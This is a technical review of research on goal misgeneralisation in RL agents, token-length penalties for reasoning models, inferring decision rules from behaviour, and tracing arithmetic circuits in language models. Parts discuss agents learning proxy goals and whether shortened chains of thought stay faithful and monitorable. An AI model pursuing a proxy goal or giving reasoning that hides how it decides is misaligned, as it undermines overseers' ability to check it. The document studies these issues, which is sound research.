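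The best possible score on a level is rarely known exactly outside small mazes, so the more realistic version estimated regret as the best score ever achieved on the level minus the current average. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than domain randomisation in the keys maze. Agents there seldom reached a high score by chance on separating levels, so the estimate of the reward they were missing was too low. The adversary also cannot replay levels that it has not encountered, so when the mixture contained no separating levels, the agents learned the intended goal only if the edits could create some.

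### Whether rarity is enough

The first theorem shows that the proxy policy is nearly as good as the intended one when separating levels are rare, but something else has to make training prefer the proxy. Langosco and colleagues suggest that proxies are easier to learn, because they use simpler features or because they provide rewards more often, as collecting keys would. The original CoinRun experiment had no separating levels, so both goals earned the same reward and only such a preference could decide which one the agent learned. In the maze with the yellow line, shape and colour had been equally reliable, but the agent usually followed colour, which shows a preference of this kind.

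The clearest evidence comes from a variation on the dish maze. The network received the maze as a stack of grids, with one grid marking the cheese and six identical grids marking the dish. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a single grid for the dish, even domain randomisation was fairly resistant to the proxy when separating levels were rare. Adding more copies of the dish grid made it much more likely to fail. Separating levels were equally rare however many copies were used, so their rarity alone cannot explain the difference.

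Learning speed is a more likely explanation for this than complexity. In a linear model, copying a feature six times leaves the local learning coefficient unchanged, because only the sum of the six weights matters. But gradient descent changes that sum six times as fast. The extra grids thus made the dish more available in Hermann and colleagues' sense, while the rule for finding it stayed the same.

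The cheese experiment by Elliott and colleagues is better evidence for the role of complexity, since they measured a lower coefficient for the corner policy than for the policy that finds the cheese. It also suggests that simplicity is not enough without suitable training data. Elliott and colleagues note that if the cheese is always in a random place, the network does not go through the stages that favour the corner. Their formula combines the effects of complexity and data. Suppose the proxy policy loses 0.5 on each separating level and has a coefficient 200 lower, about the difference between stages 2 and 3.

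| Share of separating levels | Difference in regret | Episodes before the intended policy is preferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.05 | 43,000 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 530,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 6.3 million |

If the coefficients differed by 20 instead of 200, the last figure would fall to 530,000, the same as if separating levels were ten times as common. If the coefficients were equal, 10,000 episodes would be enough for the learner to favour the intended policy by about 150 to 1, even at a share of 0.1%. With no separating levels, the learner would favour the proxy policy however long it trained.

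Longer training helped in the dish maze, as one would expect from both this formula and the first theorem. When 0.1% of levels were separating, domain randomisation gradually stopped producing dish-following agents after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse than most of the adversarial methods even after 1.5 billion steps. An explanation based on learning speed fits these results equally well. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to keep the share of separating levels and the visibility of both goals constant, and vary only how precisely the network's weights must be set to pursue each goal.

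## Charging language models for reasoning tokens

The reward for Elliott and colleagues' mouse did not penalise complex policies. For language models that reason in writing, developers often add a complexity penalty based on the number of tokens in the answer. This penalises computation per decision but not the model's description length.

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward does not penalize length, and answers often get longer during training. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote over 10,000 tokens to answer "What is 2 + 3?" Each token adds computation and waiting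 time but may not improve accuracy. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) reviews studies in which longer reasoning did not consistently improve results.

### A quick guess or worked reasoning

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, start from this basic reward:

right answer: 1 − β × length

wrong answer: 0

Length is in tokens, and β is the price of one token (their own symbol for it is γ). Suppose a model can guess in 50 tokens and be right 60% of the time, or reason for 2,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time. The average rewards are

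guess: 0.6 × (1 − 50β) = 0.6 − 30β

reasoning: 0.9 × (1 − 2,000β) = 0.9 − 1,800β

They are equal at β = 0.3/1,770, or about 0.00017. At any higher price the guess earns more, although it is wrong four times as often. Other problems have other thresholds:

| Problem | Guess in 50 tokens | Worked reasoning | Guessing pays once β exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 95% right | 99% right in 500 tokens | 0.00009 |
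| Medium (the example above) | 60% right | 90% right in 2,000 tokens | 0.00017 |
| Hard to guess | 5% right | 90% right in 2,000 tokens | 0.00047 |
| Hard to guess and long | 5% right | 50% right in 8,000 tokens | 0.00011 |

At β = 0.00015, the reward favours guessing on the easy problem and the long one, and reasoning on the other two. Guessing lowers accuracy by 4 points on the easy problem but by 45 on the long one. A correct answer of 8,000 tokens receives a reward of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, less than the reward for a wrong answer.

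### Discounts, adaptive prices and limits

Discounting the reward for a right answer, instead of subtracting from it, keeps it above the reward for a wrong one. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, October 2025) multiplies the reward for a right answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens and γ is slightly below 1. For small discounts, this is close to the basic reward with β = 1 − γ, but the discounted reward never reaches zero. In the medium problem, guessing has a higher expected reward than reasoning once 1 − γ exceeds about 0.00021.

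The paper proves that for a finite set of policies, a discount factor γ close enough to 1 ranks the most accurate policy first and breaks ties in favour of shorter successful answers. Suppose a model can be right 90% of the time using either 2,000 or 1,200 tokens. Any discount, however small, favours the shorter answers, so the model can drop 800 tokens without losing accuracy. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the problem and the available policies. Below that threshold, a shorter but less accurate policy can win. With Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, stronger discounts reliably shortened the answers but could reduce accuracy.

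The discount applies only to the reasoning. When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 point. The model sometimes left out required formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

Xiang and colleagues vary the penalty per token instead. During training, the model attempts each problem several times, and the penalty per token is β times the share of attempts that succeed, with a small minimum for problems it never solves. The penalty is therefore 15 times as large on a problem that the model solves in 15 of 16 attempts as on one that it solves once. After this training, DeepScaleR-1.5B used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, up from 2.41 times before.

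*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats an answer's length as the sign of a problem's difficulty. A right answer earns 1 + α/length^p, which the paper calls a powered penalty. With α = 4 and p = 0.5, cutting an answer from 400 tokens to 100 raises its reward from 1.2 to 1.4, while cutting one from 10,000 to 2,500 raises it only from 1.04 to 1.08. The formula therefore puts little pressure on long answers to get shorter but gives very short ones a large bonus. In the medium problem, reasoning earns 0.98 on average and the 50-token guess earns 0.94, but a 10-token guess would earn 1.36.

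The simplest variant is truncation. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives no reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. Length below that limit does not reduce the reward, so reasoning for 2,000 tokens keeps its full advantage over guessing. That advantage disappears if the reasoning runs to 8,000 tokens.

The table gives some of the results. MATH consists of competition problems harder than those in GSM8K, and AIME is an American mathematics competition. R1-Distill is a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

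| Penalty | Model | Test | Average tokens | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discount (Ayoub and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 218 → 170 | 91.1 → 91.1 |
| | Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 1,264 → 800 | 14.0 → 19.3 |
| Adaptive (Xiang and colleagues) | DeepScaleR 1.5B | MATH-500 | 2,326 → 646 | 81 → 80 |
| | | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 3,906 → 2,254 | 22 → 24 |
| Powered (Ling and colleagues) | R1-Distill 7B | GSM8K | 1,629 → 218 | 92.6 → 90.1 |
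| | | AIME 2024 | 12,816 → 9,056 | 54.7 → 55.7 |
| Truncation (Liu and colleagues) | R1-Distill 7B | MATH | 3,999 → 1,634 | 93.6 → 94.2 |
| | | AIME 2024 | 13,241 → 3,230 | 55.4 → 55.6 |

These savings are large, but the accuracy figures make the penalties look somewhat better than they are. Ayoub and colleagues compared training with and without the discount, and reported the setting that gave the shortest answers while at least matching the undiscounted run's training accuracy. In the other three studies, the first number comes from the model before the extra training, so the change in accuracy includes the effects of that training as well as the penalty. Peng and colleagues made both comparisons for a fixed penalty per token. With this penalty, R1-Distill 1.5B scored 23.3% on AIME 2025, up from 21.9% before the extra training but below the 25.0% it reached with unpenalised training. Xiang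 and colleagues also cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens. The original model averaged 3,906 on AIME, so many of its answers were probably cut off before they were finished.

Liu and colleagues argue that the training algorithm matters more than the form of the penalty. After improving the algorithm, they tried several penalties and found that each gave a different compromise between length and accuracy, but none was better on both. An 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model still lost accuracy, falling from 66.4% to 63.5% on AIME 2024 while its answers became 55% shorter. They attribute the drop in accuracy to public training data that was not good enough for so capable a model.

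### When the penalty goes wrong

Peng and colleagues expect a fixed penalty on tokens to do the most harm on difficult problems, which take many tokens to answer correctly, but their results are mixed. With a fixed penalty, DeepScaleR-1.5B lost 3.6 points on AIME 2025 but 9.7 points on GSM8K, the easiest test, where its answers shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), may be the reason. It samples several answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every answer is right, the rewards differ only because of length. Right answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens earn rewards 0.2 apart at β = 0.0001 and 0.0002 apart at a thousandth of that penalty, but the division gives both pairs the same scores. On problems that the model always solves, a smaller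 penalty therefore doesn't weaken the pressure to be brief. This follows from the formula, but it is a guess that it caused the losses on GSM8K.

A fixed-penalty version of Peng and colleagues' method provides better evidence about hard problems. R1-Distill 1.5B scored 26.5% on AIME 2025 when the penalty for reasoning tokens shrank as the share of right answers fell, and 21.9% when the penalty was fixed. The two versions scored the same on MATH-500. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, though, so the difference there is between one and two problems.

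They also found that wrong answers distort the baseline GRPO uses to score length. Suppose two of eight answers are right, with 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, and β is 0.0001. The right answers get rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, and the average over all eight is 0.15. The table shows each answer's score before it is divided by the standard deviation.

| Answer | No length penalty | Basic penalty | Lengths compared among right answers only |
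| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, 3,000 tokens | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Right, 5,000 tokens | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Wrong | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.25 |

Right answers average 4,000 tokens, but the six zeros lower the comparison length to 1,000. Even the shorter right answer, at 3,000 tokens, therefore counts as 2,000 tokens too long. The gap between the two right answers is 0.2 under either penalty. The basic penalty reduces the advantage of right answers over wrong ones, and comparing lengths only among right answers restores it.

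The experiment supports this second diagnosis less well. When Peng and colleagues put the wrong answers back into their method's baseline, accuracy barely changed and the answers got longer, although an exaggerated penalty should have made them shorter.

Truncating long answers can limit which problems a model learns from. Early in Liu and colleagues' training, all 16 of the model's attempts at a problem earned no reward for about half of the problems, mostly because the answers ran past the limit. The model could then learn only from problems it already solved with short answers, and without a remedy its answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. The researchers discarded problems on which every attempt earned the same reward. They also relaxed a cap on training updates. The cap had mostly affected rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of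 reasoning.

In the worst case, the written reasoning nearly disappears. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) counts a run as collapsed when the average reasoning drops below a threshold, such as 500 tokens on MATH-500, and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps. In runs that rewarded brevity in right answers with a weight of 0.3, adding a length penalty on wrong answers with a weight of only 0.01 caused a collapse by step 800. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be responsible here too, because when every answer to a problem is wrong, the shortest gets the best score, however small the penalty. One run that rewarded brevity only in right answers also collapsed. Xiang and colleagues also apply a length penalty to wrong answers, but they trained for only 100 steps.

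Responses can collapse even when the reward does not target length. In *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025), a model with half a billion parameters was trained on GSM8K, and its responses became little more than digits. Part of its reward was for giving an integer, and that part rose sharply as the responses shrank.

### Effort and difficulty in agents

The same question of how much effort a problem needs arises for agents, language models that work through tools such as reading and editing files. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, published in July 2026, measure wasted effort as

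(actual cost − lowest sufficient cost) / lowest sufficient cost

where cost combines time, tokens, tool calls and files read.

Most of their results come from a simulator with 121 editing tasks and no language model. The researchers built the policies by hand as baselines, so the waste figures don't measure how real agents behave. One policy, which reads every file before editing anything, has a waste of 22.1 on the simplest edits and 5.4 on the hardest. This drop is partly built in, because the policy's cost hardly varies while the lowest sufficient cost rises with difficulty.

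Yin and Feng's alternative estimates a task's scope from its wording, tries the smallest edit that might work, and reads more only if a check fails. It solved every task at 85% lower cost than the policy that reads everything. When it could not read more after a failed check, it did not solve the 18 tasks whose wording did not reveal a dependency. A stronger hand-written baseline, which searches first and follows up on what it finds, cost more overall but less on the hardest tasks.

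A small case study tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on five edits to a real software library, with three runs for each edit and prompt. Even when a thorough prompt told it to read everything first, the model opened only one to four of the ten files on average. A prompt based on the new method used 18% fewer tokens than the thorough prompt and 4% fewer than a plain one. Over 15 runs each, the success rate was 93% with the new prompt, 80% with the thorough prompt and 100% with the plain one, and some of the failures came from the provider's rate limits. This is too little evidence to tell whether current agents match their effort to the task.

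### What replaces the missing tokens

The length-penalty experiments measured length and accuracy, which don't directly show whether the model changed its strategy. Several different changes could produce the same results. The model may keep its method but repeat itself less, carry out steps inside the network without writing them down, recall the answer to a familiar problem, or use a cruder rule that is good enough for the test.

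An example from Ling and colleagues suggests that the trained model saves tokens by dropping repetition. Two friends have earned $83 and $91 towards a goal of $200, and the model must work out how much more they need. The original model adds, subtracts and then writes out the whole solution again, using 265 tokens. The trained model uses 54 tokens and still writes both steps, 83 + 91 = 174 and 200 − 174 = 26.

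On harder problems, models shorten their answers mainly by writing fewer steps. With Liu and colleagues' method, R1-Distill 7B went from 461 steps per AIME answer to 118, while the average step shrank only from 34 tokens to 29. Wrong answers shortened most, from 736 steps to 131, which suggests that much of the lost text was fruitless searching. Correct answers also shortened, from 245 steps to 108, although the two figures may not cover the same problems.

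Xiang and colleagues counted phrases associated with different kinds of reasoning before and after training. The trained model's answers were 49% as long as the original's.

| Kind of phrase | Average count per answer | Share remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploration ("what if", "suppose") | 82.9 → 43.2 | 52% |
| Repetition | 269.3 → 125.9 | 47% |
| Planning ("first", "next") | 24.0 → 10.8 | 45% |
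| Backtracking ("wait", "actually") | 34.9 → 13.3 | 38% |
| Verification ("check", "confirm") | 7.1 → 2.4 | 34% |

Planning shrank slightly more than repetition or exploration, so the counts don't support Xiang and colleagues' conclusion that the model largely preserved its planning while cutting the other two. Only backtracking and verification fell clearly faster than length. The model may now stay with its first approach more often, which would be a real change of strategy, or it may still check its work without using the words that were counted.

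Altered problems could help show how a model reaches its answers, which accuracy on standard problems cannot. If the amounts in the problem about the two friends were changed, a recalled answer would be wrong. If the original problem included an irrelevant amount, such as $20 that one friend keeps for lunch, a rule that subtracts every number from the goal would give $6 instead of $26. A model that does the right calculation without writing it out should pass both tests, though it would probably fail more often as the number of steps grows.

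Shortening a model's reasoning could also affect its faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (October 2026) examines this and whether people can still use the reasoning to oversee the model. It uses the same training setup to compare a hard limit on length, a target length stated in the prompt, and a length penalty relative to other answers to the same problem. As its title indicates, shortening does not always do harm. But written reasoning can be unfaithful at any length, so the network may still carry out a step that a short answer leaves out, and a step that remains may have had no influence on the answer.

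## Inferring the rule from behaviour

A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and many systems give no reasoning. Researchers can still infer the rule from the system's choices by using *conflict tests*, which are inputs where the candidate rules lead to different choices. Moving the coin in CoinRun created a conflict test, because heading for the coin and moving right then led to different places.

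### Two pairs of options

Suppose a system chooses between options with four numerical features. The candidates are the single-cue rule, the equal-weighting rule and a weighted combination with weights of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Two pairs are enough to tell them apart:

| Pair | Single-cue rule | Equal weighting | Weighted combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: A = (3, 0, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 1, 1.5) | A (3 to 0) | B (3 to 3.5) | A (2.7 to 0.65) |
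| 2: A = (1, 0, 0, 0), B = (0, 2, 2, 1) | A (1 to 0) | B (1 to 5) | B (0.9 to 1.1) |

Choosing A both times fits the single-cue rule, choosing B both times fits equal weighting, and choosing A and then B fits the weighted combination. Choosing B and then A fits none of the three.

The answers identify a rule only among these candidates. If the last three weights stay the same, any first weight between about 0.22 and 1.1 also gives A and then B. Narrowing down the weights takes more pairs.

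### When choices are noisy

People and language models often answer the same question differently each time, so researchers compare the *likelihood* of all the choices under each rule. Suppose the system sees each pair ten times and chooses A nine times in pair 1 and three times in pair 2. The weighted combination then matches 16 of the 20 choices, the single-cue rule 12 and equal weighting 8. If the system departs from its rule 10% of the time, a matching choice has a probability of 0.9 and any other choice 0.1, so each extra match makes the data nine times as likely. The weighted combination matches four more choices than the single-cue rule, so the data are 9⁴, or about 6,600, times as likely under it.

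Assuming a constant error rate is crude, because close decisions usually produce more errors. In pair 2, the weighted combination scores B only 0.2 higher. Under the logistic formula from the film example, a system using this rule would choose B just 55% of the time. Doubling B's features to (0, 4, 4, 2) raises this to 79% without changing which option any of the rules selects, so the test becomes more informative.

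The comparison also has to correct for flexibility. If the researcher estimates the four weights from the choices, the weighted combination can reproduce the predictions of both heuristics, so it never fits worse than they do. One common correction is the *Bayesian information criterion*, which takes minus twice the log-likelihood and adds ln *n* for each free parameter, where *n* is the number of choices. For example, if the log-likelihood for 40 choices is −11 for a single-cue rule with one parameter and −9.5 for a weighted combination with four, the single-cue rule scores 25.7 and the weighted combination scores 33.8. Lower scores are better, so the criterion favours the single-cue rule despite its slightly worse fit. Another correction is *cross-validation*, which fits each rule to some of the choices and scores it on the rest.

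Researchers should also test the whole procedure with a *recovery check*, in which they simulate a system that follows a known rule, analyse its choices in the same way and see whether the analysis identifies that rule. If the simulated system errs on 10% of its choices, the test above identifies the right rule 81% of the time with one presentation of each pair, and 98% of the time with five presentations of each and a majority vote. If the experiment used only pair 1, no number of repetitions could distinguish the single-cue rule from the weighted combination.

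### When the true rule is not on the list

One candidate always fits best, even if none of them is right. Suppose the system adds up the first two features and ignores the others. It chooses A in pair 1 (3 to 1) and B in pair 2 (1 to 2), just as the weighted combination would. Only a different pair would reveal the mistake, such as (2, 0, 0, 0) against (0, 3, 0, 0), where the weighted combination would choose A and the system chooses B. A recovery check would miss it because it simulates only rules that the researcher has thought of.

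In *two-stage tasks*, an agent chooses between two actions. Each action usually leads to its own state but sometimes to the other action's state, and one state gives rewards more often. Researchers used meta-learning to train a network to learn such tasks. They looked at how often it repeated an action after different outcomes and concluded that it used model-based reinforcement learning, which estimates the value of each state and works out which action is likely to lead to it. But other strategies can produce the same pattern of choices.

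Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained an agent of this kind and plotted how much each outcome changed its preference against its previous preference. The plot resembled that of a Bayesian learner, which updates the probability that a given state is currently the better one, rather than that of model-based reinforcement learning. The Bayesian rule only approximated the agent's behaviour, since the change in preference also depended slightly on the agent's earlier history.

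### Networks small enough to read

Instead of relying on a list of candidate rules, a researcher can train a flexible network to predict the system's choices and then work out what the network does. Ji-An and colleagues made this practical by using recurrent networks with very few units. Such a network's entire memory is one to four numbers, so a researcher can plot how each outcome changes them.

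They fitted these networks to data from monkeys, rats and mice in three reward-learning tasks, and from people in three others. Networks with two units predicted the monkeys' and rats' choices about as well as larger networks did, and four units were enough for the mice, which had a harder task. In all six tasks, the networks predicted choices better than every classical model that tracks the same number of quantities, though in some cases the improvement was small. When the choices came from simulated agents with known rules, the best network predicted them as well as the true rule did and had the right number of units.

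One of the rules they found describes how a monkey responds to a choice that goes unrewarded. In the standard model, the value of the chosen action falls towards zero. In the two-unit network, it moves towards the value of the other action:

Q(chosen) ← Q(chosen) + α [Q(other) − Q(chosen)]

Suppose the two actions have values of 0.8 and 0.2, α is 0.3 and the monkey keeps choosing the first one without reward. After four failures, the standard model gives that action a value of 0.19, so the monkey should prefer the other. Under the new rule the value is 0.34, and it can approach 0.2 but never fall below it. Repeated failure therefore makes the monkey indifferent but never makes it prefer the other action. Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a classical model, which then predicted the choices better than versions with ordinary forgetting and nearly as well as the network.

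The method needs a lot of data. The networks outperformed the classical models only with 500 to 3,000 choices per animal. The human participants had made only 150 to 200 choices each, so the researchers first trained a large network on all the participants and then trained a small one to imitate its predictions for each person. The best of these small networks had 5 to 20 units, which makes them harder to interpret. Data should be less of a problem for AI systems, since a researcher can usually test them thousands of times.

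### Charging the model for memory

Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, start with a larger network and penalise it for the information it uses. Their network has five memory variables, each with its own update rule. Every variable, and every input to an update rule, passes through a noisy channel, and training minimises

total cost = prediction loss + β × information through the channels

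The information term is a penalty equal to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a channel's output and pure noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A channel that transmits nothing adds no penalty. One that transmits a value of typical size 1 with noise of 0.1 adds about 2.3 nats at every step. Training therefore closes the channels that don't improve the predictions enough to offset the penalty, and the ones left open show what the rule depends on.

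Miller and colleagues tested whether their method could recover known rules by simulating two agents that chose between two arms whose payouts slowly changed. The first agent kept a separate running average for each arm. The network trained on its choices used two variables, each of which changed only after a choice of its own arm. The second agent tracked its average reward across both arms and used it to adjust its preference between them. The network trained on this agent's choices also used two variables, but the adjustment of one depended on the other, consistent with the agent's rule.

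They then fitted the network to 20 rats in the same task. With β = 0.003, it predicted the rats' choices about as well as the best hand-built model, and with β = 0.001 it did slightly better. The network for one rat had a variable that changed quickly and favoured rewarded actions, and a slower one that favoured repeating earlier choices whether or not they had been rewarded. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* (2025) extends the method to people and a more complex task.

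### Writing the rule as a program

A third approach is to search for a program or equation that expresses the rule. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly varies the programs that predict best. For each of three species performing a reward-learning task, the resulting programs predicted choices better than the best existing models. In *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) searched for equations that describe people's choices. In the equation they found, estimates of reward probability change nonlinearly, whereas the standard rule moves an estimate by a fixed fraction of its error.

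*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compares people with language models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The analysis covers only wrong answers, because a correct answer reveals little about how the solver found it.

The method starts with a program for the correct rule. Researchers give a language model this program and a wrong answer, and the model proposes changes to up to eight lines that might produce that wrong answer. A computer runs each edited program and keeps those that reproduce the wrong grid, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids. With 15 proposals per answer, this method explained 49% of 7,402 wrong attempts by people, 51% of Qwen3.5-27B's errors, and 54% to 63% of GPT-OSS-120B's errors, depending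 on how much reasoning effort the researchers allowed. Both are open-weight models that make plenty of errors to study, while the most capable models now solve nearly all of these puzzles.

In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the odd shape out red and the others blue. People's most common wrong answer fits a program that colours the rightmost shape red. That shortcut works for the first two examples but not the third, so the solver could have rejected it by checking the examples on the screen. Using the wrong feature was the most common type of error in both people and models. It accounted for 45% of the human errors that the method explained, and for 64% of Qwen's on puzzles that people and all the models sometimes got wrong.

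Some of these errors are debatable. In 1.7% of the human errors that the method explained, the program reproduces every example and differs from the official rule only on the test grid, so the solver's rule fits the examples as well as the intended one does.

LeGris and colleagues tested the method on 148 errors that they had produced with known programs. With an edit limit of three lines, it found a program that reproduced the error in all but one case, but it found the exact program that had produced the error in only about two-thirds of cases. Different programs can give the same grid, so a program that matches one grid shows only a possible way the solver reached the answer. A stronger test, at least for a model that can answer more questions, would be to compare its answers with those of the competing programs on new grids where the programs disagree.

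### When the method prefers simple rules

All these methods favour short explanations, which can make a system look simpler than it is. When Miller and colleagues fitted a network to a single rat's behaviour with the penalty β set to 0.03, the network used one variable, which combined seeking rewards with repeating earlier choices. It used two variables with β = 0.01 and three with β = 0.003. The rat's behaviour was the same in each case, so the number of variables partly reflects the chosen penalty. Miller and colleagues recommend fitting the network at several values of β and inspecting the results.

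Limited data has a similar effect. If a system uses an extra feature, and including it in the model improves the log-likelihood by 0.01 per choice, the Bayesian information criterion favours the extra parameter only after about 280 choices. With fewer choices, using the criterion leads to the simpler, wrong rule. Cross-validation can also favour a rule that is too simple, because a small sample doesn't determine the extra weights accurately enough to improve predictions. Ji-An and colleagues found that additional units sometimes made predictions worse, which they attribute to insufficient data. A low unit count therefore doesn't prove that the strategy is simple.

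LeGris and colleagues' method can only shorten programs or leave their length unchanged, because its edits replace lines and the software deletes any lines that no longer matter. On the puzzles with handwritten reference programs, the programs for human errors were 19.1% shorter than the reference. As a control, the researchers also applied the method to correct answers, and those programs were 5.2% shorter, so roughly a quarter of the apparent simplification came from the method itself. This control doesn't show what caused the half of the errors that the method couldn't explain. Some of them may come from rules more elaborate than the correct one, which the method is poorly suited to find.

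On the 56 puzzles that people and all the models sometimes got wrong, the error programs for the language model GPT-OSS-120B were 19% shorter than the control programs at high reasoning effort, 23% at medium and 29% at low. This suggests that a model uses simpler rules when it has less room to reason. The experiments with length penalties left that possibility open, but they changed the model's training, whereas LeGris and colleagues changed only the reasoning-effort setting.

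### Surface cues against constraints in language models

One widely shared question is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Most leading models answered "walk", although the car has to be there. The short distance is a surface cue that suggests walking, but the need for the car is an implied constraint that rules it out.

A correct answer to this question doesn't show that the model noticed the constraint, because it may simply prefer driving. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, therefore paired each of 100 such scenarios with a version in which the cue remains but the constraint no longer applies. In the car-wash example, that might be a trip to buy a gift voucher. The two versions work like the two pairs of options above:

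| Rule | Constraint applies | Constraint removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the surface cue | Wrong | Right |
| Always assume the constraint | Right | Wrong |
| Apply the constraint only where it holds | Right | Right |

Of the 14 models, seven did better on the original scenarios than on the altered ones, by 13 to 29 percentage points. Llama-4 got 21% of the originals and 50% of the altered versions wrong. If its successes on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right about 40% of the time, but it did so only 34% of the time. It therefore tended to fail one version of a scenario when it got the other right, as expected of a model that often gives the same answer to both. Two models leaned towards the surface cue, GPT-OSS-20B by 10 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 19. The other five had gaps of less than 10 points, so they had no strong lean in either direction, though they may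 still have made frequent errors on both versions.

Li and colleagues had four models reason before answering, which made them lean much more strongly towards the constraint. The table shows accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the altered versions, in percentage points.

| Model | Without a reasoning budget | With 256 reasoning tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28 | 85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 65 |
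| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 57 |

With reasoning, the models got at least 78% of the altered versions wrong, and raising the budget to 16,384 tokens hardly changed the gap. Prompts that told models to reason step by step or list the preconditions had a similar effect, raising accuracy on the originals by only 1 to 4 points on average but widening the gap by 44 to 47. Accuracy on the originals changed little in both tests, so the wider gap came mainly from new errors on the altered versions, where the models seem to have assumed that there was a catch. With error rates this high, the altered scenarios themselves are also worth checking. If some of them still suggest that the constraint applies, a model could reason sensibly and be marked wrong. Several of these models now have successors, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

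Stating the constraint usually helped. It raised accuracy by 29 points for Llama-4 and by 23 to 25 points for the two GPT-OSS models, but by only 2 for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with adding a neutral sentence of similar length. Most of the models that benefited can evidently use the constraint once it is stated. Their answers alone are not enough to tell whether they had failed to infer it from the original scenario or had inferred it without using it. Li and colleagues therefore also examined two open-weight models with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a network into another.

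## Tracing rules inside networks: arithmetic, reasoning and planning

Several rules can fit the same behaviour, so researchers also look for the rule inside the network. In activation patching, they copy an internal value from one run into another and measure how much the answer changes. In ablation, they switch off part of the network by setting its value to zero or to its average over many inputs. Both methods test whether the network uses that part. A classifier that can read a fact from the network's internal values shows only that the information is there.

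Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, applied both methods to arithmetic in four language models: GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023), and Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B (2024). They concluded that the models calculate with many narrow rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics". Later researchers found similar components but dispute this conclusion for addition.

### Finding the neurons behind an answer

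Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between the tokens of the prompt, and an *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), which processes the information at each token with thousands of neurons. To find out which components matter for "226 − 68 =", the researchers first ran the model on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded its internal values. They then ran it on 226 − 68 and replaced the output of one component with the recorded one. If that component matters, the probability of 158 should fall or the probability of 38 should rise. They measured the effect as

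½ × [(P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158)]

where P is a probability before patching and P* is the same probability afterwards. If patching raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4, the two terms are 2 and 1, and the effect is 1.5.

In Llama3-8B, the model the researchers describe in most detail, only a few attention heads mattered. These copied the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, where the MLPs in the middle and late layers produced the answer. When the researchers fixed all the other components at their average values, the remaining circuit preserved 96% of the correct answer's score, on a scale where 0% is the score with every component averaged out and 100% is the intact model's score.

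Patching single neurons narrowed the circuit further. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to compute the answers. For each operation, such as addition or subtraction, roughly 45% of the important neurons were important for that operation alone.

### Many narrow rules, one answer

Nikankin and colleagues plotted a neuron's activity for every pair of numbers to see what the neuron responds to. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output weights raise the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to a pattern in only one of the numbers, such as whether the first is even. These often pass information to later layers instead of directly raising the score of an answer.

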